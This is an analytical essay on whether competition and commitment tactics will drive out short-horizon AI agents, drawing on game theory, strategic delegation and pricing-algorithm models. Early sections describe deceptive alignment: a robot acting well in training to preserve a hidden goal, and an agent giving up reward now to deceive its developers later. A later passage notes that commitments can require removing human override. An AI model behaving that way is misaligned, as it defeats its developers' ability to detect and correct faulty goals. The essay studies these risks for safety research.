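# Will competition drive out short-horizon AI agents?

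## Short-horizon agents, commitment and the argument that competition removes them

A short-horizon, or *myopic*, AI agent chooses what to do based only on near-term consequences. Examples include a program that sets today's price to maximise today's profit, and a language model that tries to do well on its current task and gives no weight to anything afterwards. A far-sighted agent will give something up now for a larger gain later. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, consider a short horizon a safety property, because an AI system that deceives its developers usually has to behave well for a while first, and an agent that gives no weight to the future has little reason to attempt such a deception.

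Game theory gives a reason to doubt this idea. An agent that always takes its best available option will give in whenever an opponent has made giving in the best option, which opponents can do by committing in advance to a threat or a rule. If they do this often enough, the firms, negotiators and states that deploy short-horizon agents (their *deployers*, or principals in economics) will lose money or ground, and may switch to agents that look further ahead. Only systems that nobody uses would then have the safety property. How likely that is depends a good deal on what "myopic" means.

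### Three things called myopia

People call an agent "short-horizon" if it plans only a short way ahead, if it was trained in a certain way, or if its decision rule doesn't let it commit to future actions. An agent can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

The planning horizon is the most familiar. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, an agent typically maximises *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the present reward counts. In a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, Dakara and abramdemski describe a perfectly myopic agent as one that optimises for the current query or task without trying to influence later outcomes.

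"Current" can cover different lengths of time. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes systems that care about the return on a single action from systems that care about reward over a whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. An episode can be long, and a system that treats its entire deployment as one episode has plenty of room to scheme, bargain, bluff and build a reputation within it. The two kinds of system behave identically when developers give a single reward at the end of an episode, as they commonly do with language models.

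A language-model agent's horizon may be set by a single line in its prompt. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a fixed resource, and told them to maximise their utility for the present round and ignore future ones. The agents chose best responses (the action that gives the highest utility given what the others do) and over repeated rounds reached the Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own action. When the prompt did not state the number of rounds, the agents drifted between short-term and long-term play and the results became unstable. A deployer can remove a short horizon of this kind by editing a sentence, so if competition does drive out such agents, it could do so quickly.

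*Myopic training* is a procedure that rewards each step or episode by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train this way in *MONA*, which pairs short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a much-cited post, warns that training an agent this way does not guarantee that it will reason myopically.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that an agent trained to value only immediate reward can still learn to act for later reward. In its test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. With the discount factor γ set to 0, only the current round counts, so the agent should always defect, and under plain training it nearly always did. The researchers then trained a population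 of agents in parallel and periodically replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, the far-sighted choice, although the reward was unchanged. A simple learning rule without a population also failed the test in three runs out of five, cooperating 80–90% of the time. That agent mostly repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, and its value estimates for the two actions never diverged.

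*Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 essay, generalises from the population result. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment at the core of training, can favour only what helps within an episode, whereas an outer loop that copies winners can favour what helps across episodes. Markets also copy winners, so selection might remove short horizons even where no rival is threatening anyone, because patient agents do better.

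A toy example in *Open Problems with Myopia* shows why someone might want a myopic agent. An agent can press a button that earns it +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts both episodes doesn't press, since pressing nets −9, but an agent that counts only the present one does. Safety researchers hope the agent will press, because not pressing resembles deception in that the agent gives up a reward now for a larger one later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives an example of such deception. A robot has acquired the goal of reaching corner B of a grid, but its developers train it for two episodes to reach corner A and then deploy it for three. If it heads for B at once, training overwrites its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, its goal survives and it reaches B three times. Deception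 helps the robot only if its goal extends across training updates. Otherwise, a misaligned robot goes straight to B, where its developers can see the fault and correct it.

A zero discount rate does not quite secure this. Suppose the agent at the button knows that its predecessor, one episode back, reasoned just as it does. If it presses, the predecessor very probably pressed too, and the present episode is worth 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, the predecessor probably refrained, and the episode is worth 0. Refraining therefore looks nine points better even to an agent that cares only about the present episode. *Open Problems with Myopia* proposes a "dumb decision theory" that ignores such correlations, breaks any bargain with the agent's other selves, and cannot precommit. Causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, comes close. But an agent using it would notice that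 the theory does badly on many problems and would rewrite itself to use a cleverer one, which the dumb decision theory is supposed to forbid.

This inability to precommit is the sense of myopia most vulnerable to competition. It also has the least to do with time, since a far-sighted agent can be unable to precommit too. A commenter defending the idea under the post concedes "some slight awkwardness", because agents with the cleverer rule will earn more in the decision problems that agents actually meet.

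### What a commitment does to an agent that best responds

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly. The commitment is credible when others believe it. The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each may hold course or yield. Let the payoffs be these, with the row driver's first:

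| | Other yields | Other holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **Hold** | 4, 0 | −3, −3 |

A driver does best to hold if the other yields, getting 4 instead of 2, and to yield if the other holds, getting 0 instead of −3. When neither knows what the other will do, there is a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which each holds with probability 2/5 and has an expected payoff of 1.2.

Suppose one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view. The other driver can now get 0 by giving way or −3 by holding. An agent that best responds gives way, and the committed rival gets 4. This is the rival's *Stackelberg value*, the most a player can get by committing first to a strategy to which the other then best responds. The other driver has to see the wheel go, because a driver who hasn't seen it may well hold, and then both get −3.

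The yielding driver's payoff was 3 higher than it would have been in a crash, but 1.2 or 2 lower than if the steering wheels could not be removed, depending on how the two drivers would then have played.

The result does not depend on a short horizon either. In a single encounter, even the most far-sighted agent faces 0 or −3 if it arrives after its rival has thrown away the wheel. The horizon begins to matter when there are further encounters. Suppose a driver has a reputation for holding course, with probability *q*, against anyone who throws a wheel away. A rival who does so then expects 4(1 − *q*) − 3*q*, which is less than the 2 it would get if both yielded once *q* exceeds 2/7. But to maintain that reputation, the driver must sometimes take −3 when it could have 0, and a myopic agent will never do that.

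Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) applies this reasoning to advanced AI. The essay concerns "consequentialists", by which Kokotajlo means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came to be what they are. Such agents are bullies, since they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, since they give in to credible threats. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. The order depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment while still free to choose, not on clock time.

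The result is a race to commit early, when everyone knows least, and both sides may commit without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for splitting the gains of a deal, as its threshold. They meet years later and end up at war.

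One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that software can bind itself by changing its own code, and that some AI systems will be hard to retaliate against. But he describes his claims as weakly held and concedes that concern for reputation usually prevails at ordinary stakes, since even a pure consequentialist will not hand over lunch money if that invites more bullying. I think this concession is significant. Kokotajlo's cowards weigh the future and still submit once the stakes are high enough, so the essay gives no special reason to single out short-horizon agents, except that they lack the protection of reputation at ordinary stakes. Even a long future may not fully protect an agent. The folk theorem says that repeated play can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, which leaves room for whoever commits first to pick a lopsided one.

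*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind report, makes a blunter claim about products. It predicts an arms race in commitments among AI assistants, in which the most successful, from the user's point of view, will be those that commit fastest and hardest. If Rita and Robert disagree about a restaurant, a new hire or a supplier, and Rita's assistant commits first, Rita gets her way. This prediction rests on the logic of the game of Chicken, not on tests of actual assistants. It also assumes that the other party commits more slowly. Two assistants that commit equally fast and equally hard get a payoff of −3 each. The report acknowledges that Robert may bypass the assistant, that he may lose trust in Rita, and that neither of them may realise the assistant is to blame.

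### From losing a game to disappearing

An agent that keeps losing at Chicken disappears only if people stop using it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes developers and users discarding and replacing agents according to how they perform after deployment, and says this pressure might grow. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates this process with 512 users. Each user can learn which model and general attitude another user has chosen for their assistant, and roughly how satisfied that user is, but not the strategy the assistant follows. Users therefore copy choices that seem to work without knowing why they work.

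The closest to a complete argument that exploited agents disappear concerns morally constrained agents, not short-horizon ones. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, start from Hendrycks's argument that unconstrained AI systems have a competitive edge because they can take any profitable action, and add that a visible constraint also changes how other people behave. In their model, people play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma through an AI of their choice, either an unconstrained one or one that can only cooperate. Some people are selfish. Others would cooperate if they expected cooperation in return, but cannot recognise one another. Choosing the cooperate-only AI lets them do so, but it also gives selfish players a partner who cannot retaliate. The selfish earn more and become more common, and use of the constrained AI eventually falls to zero.

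In that model, the party that stays flexible wins by exploiting the party that has bound itself. Evidently, being able to commit doesn't guarantee safety from exploitation, because it matters what one commits to. Ao and Wu also find that the outcome can change if people may refuse to deal after seeing the other side's AI. In one equilibrium, everybody then adopts the constrained system and nobody is exploited, though other equilibria still favour the selfish.

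The case against short-horizon agents comes largely from these separate literatures. The idea of an agent that cannot precommit comes from writing on myopia, the idea of a rival that can comes from bargaining theory, and the idea that users drop agents that earn less comes from work on selection. The combined argument needs five premises.

1. Myopic agents give way to commitments.
2. Giving way costs their deployers.
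3. Deployers notice.
4. A longer horizon would cure the loss.
5. No rule, defence or mutual restraint offsets it.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. A myopic agent gives way almost by definition if it best responds and sees the commitment, but deployed systems may not do either reliably, as the drifting agents of Yao and colleagues suggest. The size of the loss is less certain because it depends on how often the agent meets committed rivals. An agent that earns 2 in most encounters and 0 in one out of fifty loses 2% of its total payoff, which a deployer could easily attribute to bad luck. Foresight does not always prevent the loss. In the game of chicken, a far-sighted driver whose rival has already thrown away the steering wheel yields like anyone else, and two far-sighted drivers racing to throw theirs away may both do worse than a myopic one. Whether anything offsets the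 loss depends partly on people and institutions, which can refuse to deal with a bully, bind an agent from outside, or outlaw the threat.

Which agent deployers keep also depends on whether they compare absolute or relative payoffs. An agent that yields to a committed rival earns 0 while the rival earns 4, but if it holds, both earn −3. A deployer who cares about absolute payoff should keep the agent that yields, while one who cares about payoff relative to the competitor's should prefer the agent that holds, since it finishes level with its rival. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that selecting systems by relative performance turns one agent's loss into another's gain, and could encourage aggression and spite.

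## Owners who give their managers distorted goals

Economists studied deployers who choose an agent for its effect on rivals well before anyone applied the idea to AI, and they call the practice strategic delegation. John Vickers published a model of it in 1985. In the model in Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), two firms each have an owner, who cares only about profit, and a manager, who makes the daily decisions. The owners first choose how to pay their managers. The managers, who know each other's contracts, then compete once.

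An owner may reward a manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue, α × profit + (1 − α) × sales. Profit is sales minus costs, so a manager maximising this mixture behaves as if each unit cost only α times its true cost. Rewarding sales therefore affects the manager in the same way as a production subsidy.

### Why both owners reward sales

Suppose the firms choose quantities *q*₁ and *q*₂, and the market price exceeds unit cost by 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output. Firm 1's profit is (1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)*q*₁. A manager who maximises profit alone chooses *q*₁ = (1 − *q*₂)/2. If both managers do this, each firm produces 1/3, the margin on each unit is 1/3, and each owner earns 1/9, or 0.111.

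Now let owner *i* distort the manager's goal by the equivalent of a subsidy *s*ᵢ. The manager maximises (1 + *s*ᵢ − *Q*)*q*ᵢ and so chooses *q*ᵢ = (1 + *s*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ)/2. Solving the two managers' equations together gives an output of (1 + 2*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)/3 and a margin of (1 − *s*₁ − *s*₂)/3. The owner's true profit is the product of the two:

(1 − *s*₁ − *s*₂)(1 + 2*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)/9.

Take a subsidy of 0.2. If the unit cost is 1, this means a contract that puts 80% of the weight on profit and 20% on sales. When only one owner distorts, that firm produces 0.467, its rival cuts back to 0.267, and the margin falls to 0.267. When both distort, each produces 0.4 at a margin of 0.2. The owners' profits, with the row owner's first, are:

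| | Other rewards profit only | Other also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward profit only** | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.071, 0.124 |
| **Also reward sales** | 0.124, 0.071 | 0.080, 0.080 |

The owners face a prisoner's dilemma. Rewarding sales earns an owner 0.124 instead of 0.111 if the other owner doesn't do it, and 0.080 instead of 0.071 if the other owner does. Both owners therefore reward sales, and each earns 28% less than if neither had. Customers benefit because the price falls.

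If the owners could pick any subsidy, each would choose 0.2. Maximising the profit formula gives a best response of *s*ᵢ = (1 − *s*ⱼ)/4, and the two owners' best responses meet at that value. Against a rival that maximises only profit, the best subsidy is 0.25, which earns the firm its Stackelberg profit of 0.125.

The pressure weakens as the number of firms grows. With *n* identical firms, the equilibrium subsidy in this example is (*n* − 1)/(*n*² + 1), which is 0.089 for ten firms and about 0.01 for a hundred. Fershtman and Judd prove that the distortion disappears in the limit. A monopolist also has no reason to distort its manager's goals, so the argument applies mainly to markets where a few large rivals watch each other.

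### Competing in prices reverses the incentive

Quantities in this example are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm produces more, the other's best response is to produce less. Prices are usually strategic complements, so when one firm raises its price, its rival's best response is to raise its own. Fershtman and Judd show that owners whose firms sell differentiated products and compete on price will penalise their managers for sales, because a manager with that incentive will charge more and the rival's manager will then raise prices too.

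For instance, suppose each firm sells 1 − *m*ᵢ + *m*ⱼ/2 units, where *m*ᵢ is its markup over cost and *m*ⱼ is its rival's. If both managers maximize only profit, each sets a markup of 0.667 and each owner earns 0.444. The equilibrium distortion is now equivalent to a tax of 1/11 on each unit. If only one owner imposes it, that owner earns 0.446 and the rival earns 0.461. If both do, each earns 0.463. Distorting the manager's goal is again the better choice whatever the other owner does, but this time both owners gain at their customers' expense.

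When only one owner distorts its manager's goals, its firm earns 0.446 instead of 0.444, but its rival earns 0.461. An owner who looks only at its own profit should keep that manager. An owner who judges managers against the competition might fire the manager, even though the manager raised the firm's profit. When firms compete in quantities, the firm with the distorted manager earns more than it otherwise would and more than its rival.

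### A myopic manager can have a distorted goal

In both examples, only the owners need to look ahead, because they choose the contracts knowing how the managers will react. The managers meet once, and each maximises what its contract rewards at that moment.

Giving the exploited owner a more patient manager would not help. Facing a rival that produces 0.467, a far-sighted manager who wants only profit produces 0.267 and earns 0.071, the same as a myopic one. Competition here removes the undistorted goal. This is a problem for the argument that exploited deployers will switch to longer horizons, because they can keep the short horizon and change the agent's goal instead.

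The same remedy works in Chicken. A myopic driver whose rival has thrown away the steering wheel will yield, because yielding gets 0 and holding course gets −3. If the driver's employer deducts 4 points for yielding, yielding gets −4 and the driver holds course. A rival who knows this before throwing away the wheel does best to yield, and the driver's employer gets 4. If both employers deduct the points, both drivers hold course and each employer gets −3.

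Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, get the result with software that has even less foresight. Their agents minimise regret: over many rounds, they adjust their play until no single fixed action would have done much better. They have no "theory of mind" and never try to punish or reward one another. Each user enters a private figure, such as a production cost, and leaves the agent to play.

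In their version of quantity competition, two users who enter their true cost of 1/2 earn 1/36 each. A user who enters 3/8 while the other is truthful earns 1/32. When both choose strategically, each enters 2/5 and earns 1/50. These profits are a quarter of those in the example above because the market is smaller. Each user is in effect a Fershtman–Judd owner who distorts the agent's goal by lying to the agent about costs.

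Users are not always worse off when both misreport their goals to their agents. Kolumbus and Nisan give a game in which one player has a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the other does, and both users end up better off after misreporting. In games resembling matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed, both get the same payoffs as they would with truthful reports. But in some markets with unequal costs, the lower-cost firm can understate its costs so far that the other firm's agent stops producing. A truthful, far-sighted agent in the losing firm's place, facing the same declared costs, would have no profitable output to choose either.

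This is partly good news for safety researchers, because an agent that overvalues today's sales still has no reason to behave well now in order to deceive its developers later. But the deployer has deliberately given the agent a goal different from their own, and the agent will pursue it even when doing so gives the deployer no strategic benefit.

### What rivals have to know

Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the other's contract, and the result depends heavily on this. If the rival's manager cannot see the contract and expects an ordinary competitor, it produces 1/3 whatever the subsidy. A hidden subsidy *s* then changes the owner's profit from 1/9 to 1/9 − *s*²/4, which is always a loss. For example, the owner earns 0.101 at *s* = 0.2. With a visible contract, the profit is 1/9 + *s*/9 − 2*s*²/9. The middle term makes the distortion worthwhile, and it comes entirely from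 the rival cutting back.

A visible contract is little better if the owner can secretly rewrite it. Suppose an owner announces a reward for sales and the rival's manager cuts output to 0.267 in response. The owner would then want to return to rewarding profit alone, because a profit-only manager would produce 0.367 and earn 0.134 instead of 0.124. A rival who foresees the switch has no reason to cut output.

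Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, finds that hidden contracts cannot act as commitments if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and that owner and agent value income and effort in the same way. Katz expects these conditions usually to fail. When they do, terms that an owner wrote only to motivate an agent or share risk may also commit the agent credibly towards others. *Commitments with Third Parties*, a separate analysis of bargaining, finds that even a public, irrevocable contract helps only if the principal can stop talking to the agent afterwards, or can keep the agent from talking to the opponent. If all three can keep negotiating, the principal does no better than it would alone.

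Visibility also matters when goals arise through selection rather than design. In *What to Maximize If You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) study a population in which people with different goals meet at random and those who earn more become more common. They prove that in almost every game with smoothly adjustable actions, some amount of almost every kind of distortion raises a player's true payoff. The profit formulas above show why. The loss from playing slightly wrongly grows with the square of the distortion, *s*², while the gain from the opponent's reaction grows with *s*, so the gain is larger when *s* is small enough. A population of pure payoff maximisers therefore doesn't last.

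That proof assumes that people can see each other's goals. Heifetz and colleagues also analyse a game that approaches the quantity example as the two firms' products become interchangeable. In that limit, the surviving distortion is 0.2. If players cannot see each other's goals in a fraction ρ of their encounters, the distortion becomes 2(1 − ρ)/(10 − ρ), which is 0.105 when goals are hidden in half of encounters and 0.022 when they are hidden in nine in ten. It reaches zero only when goals are never visible. Ao and Wu, reviewing this literature, report that several papers reach the same conclusion for the fully hidden case. Among these they cite Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), who find that with random matching and hidden preferences, selection weakly favours people who simply maximise their payoff.

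People can also fake their goals. In a model by Heifetz and colleagues, players can send misleading signals about their goals but lose some payoff by doing so. Some real distortion survives, and the players exaggerate it. When the loss equals the square of the gap between true and displayed distortion, the population in the limiting example settles at a true value of 0.163 and displays 0.204. If faking carried no penalty, opponents would ignore the signals.

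All these models assume that agents play an equilibrium given their goals, and *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* warns that findings about which preferences survive can fail without that assumption. But agents that meet often enough may not need to see each other's contracts. Kolumbus and Nisan's agents don't see what the other user entered and respond only to the other agent's play, yet the misreporting user still benefits. A user can easily steer myopic learners this way, provided the false figure stays in place long enough for them to adjust.

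### Choosing the goals of AI agents

An owner can change a human manager's pay but has limited control over what the manager wants. Owners have more control over the goals of an AI system. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a "preference selection game" in which people first choose the reward functions of their AI agents and the agents then bargain over a surplus. Each person would like an agent that is less desperate to reach a deal than they are. If everyone chooses such an agent, fewer deals happen, and Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus. They raise this as a possibility for others to study and don't estimate how likely it is.

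*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a formal vocabulary for such situations. A delegation game has one set of actions and two sets of payoffs, one for the agents who act and one for the principals they act for. An agent is aligned to the degree that its preferences match its principal's. The paper argues that good outcomes for the principals generally require agents that are aligned and capable, both individually and as a group. It does not study how principals respond to each other's choice of agent. Those responses matter in the quantity example, where the owners' joint profit is 0.222 with two aligned managers, 0.196 with one, and 0.160 with none, yet each owner gains by making its own manager less aligned.

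Some evidence suggests that users can gain by misdescribing themselves to AI agents, though for a different reason. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) proves that the most a user can gain by lying to an agent is the difference between the payoff when the agent is told the truth and the payoff from the best action that any report could have led it to take. For example, if an agent may bid no more than 40% of the value its user reports, but the best bid is half the true value, the user can get the best bid by overstating the value by 25%. Dube imposed a cap of this kind on language models from five providers, and with every model, inflated reports recovered money that honest reports left unclaimed.

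In Dube's analysis, the other side's proxies do not adapt, so a user has no reason to lie to a proxy that already makes its best available move. In Kolumbus and Nisan's analysis, users lie even to agents that optimise competently, because the lie changes what the rival's agent does. Making an agent more loyal and more capable would remove the incentive to lie in Dube's analysis but not in Kolumbus and Nisan's.

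Whether AI agents make good commitment devices depends on what others can verify. Few contracts are easier to renegotiate in secret than a goal written in a prompt. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent protocol, an emerging standard under which an agent publishes an "Agent Card" listing its provider, version and capabilities. A counterparty can identify the system it faces from the card, but the card does not certify how that system will behave.

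The commitment can work even if it is sometimes broken. In Ao and Wu's model of AI systems that can only cooperate, a small chance that a user can bypass the restriction may make the system more attractive, since others still respond to the visible restriction and the user occasionally gets to defect. This works only while bypasses are rare enough for others to keep cooperating. Making the restriction harder to see makes the system less attractive and weakens the commitment.

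A deployer who wants the full benefit therefore has reason to make the agent's goal public and hard to change. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which increases the incentive to hand decisions to AI agents. For example, a sales-minded pricing agent may need to be beyond its owner's power to overrule before it can persuade a rival to cut production, but then the owner could not correct it if the goal turned out to be a mistake, however short the agent's horizon.

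## A committed pricing algorithm against a seller that maximises today's profit

Many online sellers already let software set their prices and rarely reprogram it. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 European Commission finding that most online firms tracked their competitors' prices and that two-thirds of those firms used pricing software. Much of this software follows simple rules, such as matching or undercutting a competitor. Such a rule can act as a commitment because it fixes the seller's reaction before the rival picks a price.

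*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models what a firm can do to a rival that maximises only its current-period profit, when the firm commits to a pricing algorithm that reacts faster than the rival can. This is the closest formal model to the worry about short-horizon agents.

### Speed, commitment and punishment

Two firms sell similar products. The slower firm can change its price only at the start of each period. The algorithmic firm also sets a price at the start, but it then sees the slower firm's price and can change its own before the period ends.

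The speed parameter, α, is the fraction of the period that remains once the algorithm has reacted. If the algorithm can reprice every 15 minutes and its rival every hour, α is 3/4. At α = 0 the firms always set prices at the same time, and at α = 1 the algorithm reacts instantly.

The commitment parameter is the product βγ, where γ is the probability that the firm cannot reprogram its algorithm at the start of the next period and β is the weight it puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. If the slower firm reprices daily and the algorithmic firm rewrites its rule about once a month, γ is roughly 0.97. Full commitment means βγ approaches 1, so the firm is very patient and almost never rewrites its rule.

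The algorithm contains a target price for each firm. As long as the slower firm charges its target, the algorithm charges its own. If the slower firm charges anything else, the algorithm switches to its best-response price. This is a mild punishment, since the firm using the algorithm would want to charge that price anyway.

The slower firm will charge its target only if no other price would earn it more. For every alternative price *p*, its profit at the target must be at least

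(1 − α) × (profit from *p* before the algorithm reacts) + α × (profit from *p* afterwards).

Undercutting is profitable only until the algorithm reacts, so a higher α makes it less attractive. The slower firm is myopic because it ignores future periods, but it anticipates how the algorithm will react within the current one.

### What each firm earns

In Brown and MacKay's main example, production is free and each firm sells 1 − ¾ × (its own price) + ½ × (the other firm's price). The outcomes are:

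| | Algorithmic firm's price | Myopic seller's price | Algorithmic firm's profit | Myopic seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither speed nor commitment** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Full commitment, no speed** | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| **Full speed, no commitment** | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| **Full speed and commitment** | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| **Collusion** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

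A firm that can commit only to a fixed price gains very little. It raises its price to 1.14, and the myopic seller raises its own by less, takes some of its customers and earns more than it does. Prices are strategic complements here, so commitment softens competition for both firms. In the earlier example of quantity competition, by contrast, one owner's commitment cost the other about a third of its profit.

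Who benefits depends on how quickly the algorithm responds. If the algorithm charged 1.93 whatever the myopic seller did, the seller would charge 1.31 and earn 1.29. But if the algorithm responds instantly when the seller cuts its price below a target of 2.15, the seller's best cut is to 1.14, which earns it 0.76. It earns the same amount by charging 2.15, which is above the cartel price, and in the model it does so.

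Commitment matters because, when its rival charges 2.15, the algorithmic firm could cut its own price to 1.38 and earn 1.44 today instead of 1.21. A rival that expected this cut would not charge 2.15.

The algorithmic firm's profit is 61% higher than under simultaneous pricing, while the myopic seller's is about 1.6% higher. With the same demand formula, consumer surplus (the value buyers receive beyond what they pay) falls from 2.25 to 0.98, slightly below the 1.00 under collusion.

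A deployer who looks only at the myopic agent's profit would see nothing wrong, even though the agent's sales fall from 0.75 units to 0.35 and its price more than doubles. Its share of all units sold falls from 50% to 36%.

The algorithmic firm also needs a large speed advantage to earn more than the myopic seller. With full commitment, it earns less until α reaches about 0.4, and it earns more than its share of collusive profit once α passes about 0.5. Additional slow rivals weaken its position gradually, and with ten of them prices are still 18% above the competitive level.

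### A harsher threat can cause a real loss

The myopic seller keeps its profit only because the punishment is mild. Brown and MacKay also consider an algorithm that punishes by charging no more than cost, which is zero in the example. A seller that deviated from its target would then do best to charge 0.67, earning 0.33. With full speed and commitment, the algorithmic firm can choose targets that leave the seller only 0.33, less than half of what it earns under simultaneous pricing, while earning about 1.49 itself.

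A threat to match any price has the opposite effect. A seller facing instant price matching knows that both firms will charge whatever it charges, so it picks the collusive price of 2 and each firm earns 1. With the same horizon and speed disadvantage, the myopic seller can therefore earn 0.33, 0.76 or 1, depending on the threat.

Deployers of myopic agents have most to fear from a rival that can credibly threaten to sell at cost if the seller leaves its target. This threat is harder for the algorithmic firm to make credible than the best-response punishment. If the seller left its target anyway, the firm would earn nothing until the seller gave in or the firm rewrote its algorithm, whereas the best-response punishment would be the firm's most profitable option at that point.

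### Absolute profit, relative profit and survival

If the punishment is the mild one and deployers keep whichever agent earns them most, the myopic agent's deployer has no obvious reason to drop it. The agent earns 0.76, slightly more than it did before the rival bought its algorithm. If deployers instead compare the agent with its rival, they will see that it used to earn the same and now earns 37% less.

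Speed gives deployers a similar choice. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, consider firms that can reprice either once or twice per period and make no longer commitment. Demand differs from the example above, and the profits, with the row firm's first, are:

| | Other slow | Other fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.08, 1.21 |
| **Fast** | 1.21, 1.08 | 1.00, 1.00 |

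A firm with a fast rival earns 8% more by staying slow than by catching up (1.08 against 1.00), because two equally fast firms compete prices back down. The rival gains even more from this arrangement, so a manager whose bonus depends on beating the competitor would upgrade anyway. That would lower both firms' profits and the prices customers pay.

Relative profit can affect even an owner who isn't trying to out-earn a rival, since profits pay for growth. In the coercion example, the algorithmic firm has about 1.6 times as much to reinvest as the myopic seller. If it spends the extra money on advertising or cheaper production, it can reduce the myopic seller's future profit. Market share can have a similar effect where high-volume sellers get better terms from suppliers. Brown and MacKay's model holds demand and costs fixed, so it doesn't show how quickly such an advantage would grow, or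 whether the high prices would attract new competitors before it did.

The winning software compares the rival's current price with a target and applies a formula. It does not plan or give up anything now for a later gain. In the model, it is the firm that values future profits, when it writes the rule. Competitors could therefore copy the winner by buying faster software and keeping its rules fixed, without deploying an agent that looks ahead.

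If they all did so, none would have a speed advantage. Brown and MacKay (2025) mention a possible arms race, as in high-frequency trading, because an algorithmic firm in their model always gains from more speed. But faster isn't always better for software that learns. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) study firms that choose how quickly their algorithms adjust towards higher current profit. Each firm is better off charging a low price whatever the other does, so the algorithms always end up at the competitive price, but the firms earn more on the way if prices fall slowly. Under strategic complements, an algorithm that cuts its price quickly makes the rival's algorithm cut faster too. In one example, a firm whose rival learns at speed 1 does best with a speed of about 0.91. Under strategic substitutes, a firm always gains by learning faster.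 In both cases the algorithms are myopic, and only their owners consider the whole path of profits.

### Whether a longer horizon protects the seller

Brown and MacKay (2025) also let the slower firm value future profits, and the coercive outcome remains an equilibrium. The algorithm reacts only to the current price, and the seller's price today doesn't affect the chance that the algorithmic firm will rewrite the algorithm tomorrow. A patient seller therefore faces the same choice each period as a myopic one and has no reason to choose differently. In the example, it still earns 0.76.

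If both firms are patient and take past behaviour into account, they may be able to sustain something like ordinary collusion, in which the slower firm would earn 1. But the algorithmic firm would then earn 1 instead of 1.21, so it has little reason to cooperate unless the slower firm can make coercion unprofitable. The slower firm could refuse the target price for months in the hope of better terms. This can't work if the algorithmic firm is fully committed, only if it can still rewrite its algorithm and takes the refusals into account when it does.

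The seller loses little by refusing, however, and doesn't need a long horizon to do so. At the coercive prices, it earns 0.76 whether it complies or charges 1.14. The algorithmic firm, by contrast, earns 1.21 if the seller complies and only 0.82 if it doesn't. It can win over a seller that cares only about its own profit by offering slightly more, but a seller that dislikes earning less than its rival will demand a larger share.

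For instance, suppose the slower firm's owner tells its myopic agent to maximise its own profit minus a tenth of the rival's. If the algorithmic firm knows this and punishes as before, it must choose targets that give the slower firm a profit of about 0.80, and its own profit falls to about 1.18. The owner gains about 5% by changing the agent's goal but not its horizon. As with the sales-minded managers, the instruction helps only if the rival knows about it.

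A less sophisticated seller can even do better than one that understands the threat. Brown and MacKay replace the slower firm with one that knows only its own past prices and profits. It tries a price, estimates whether profit is rising or falling, and moves its price a step in the direction that raises profit. Two such firms that set prices simultaneously reach the competitive price of 1 if their steps are small enough.

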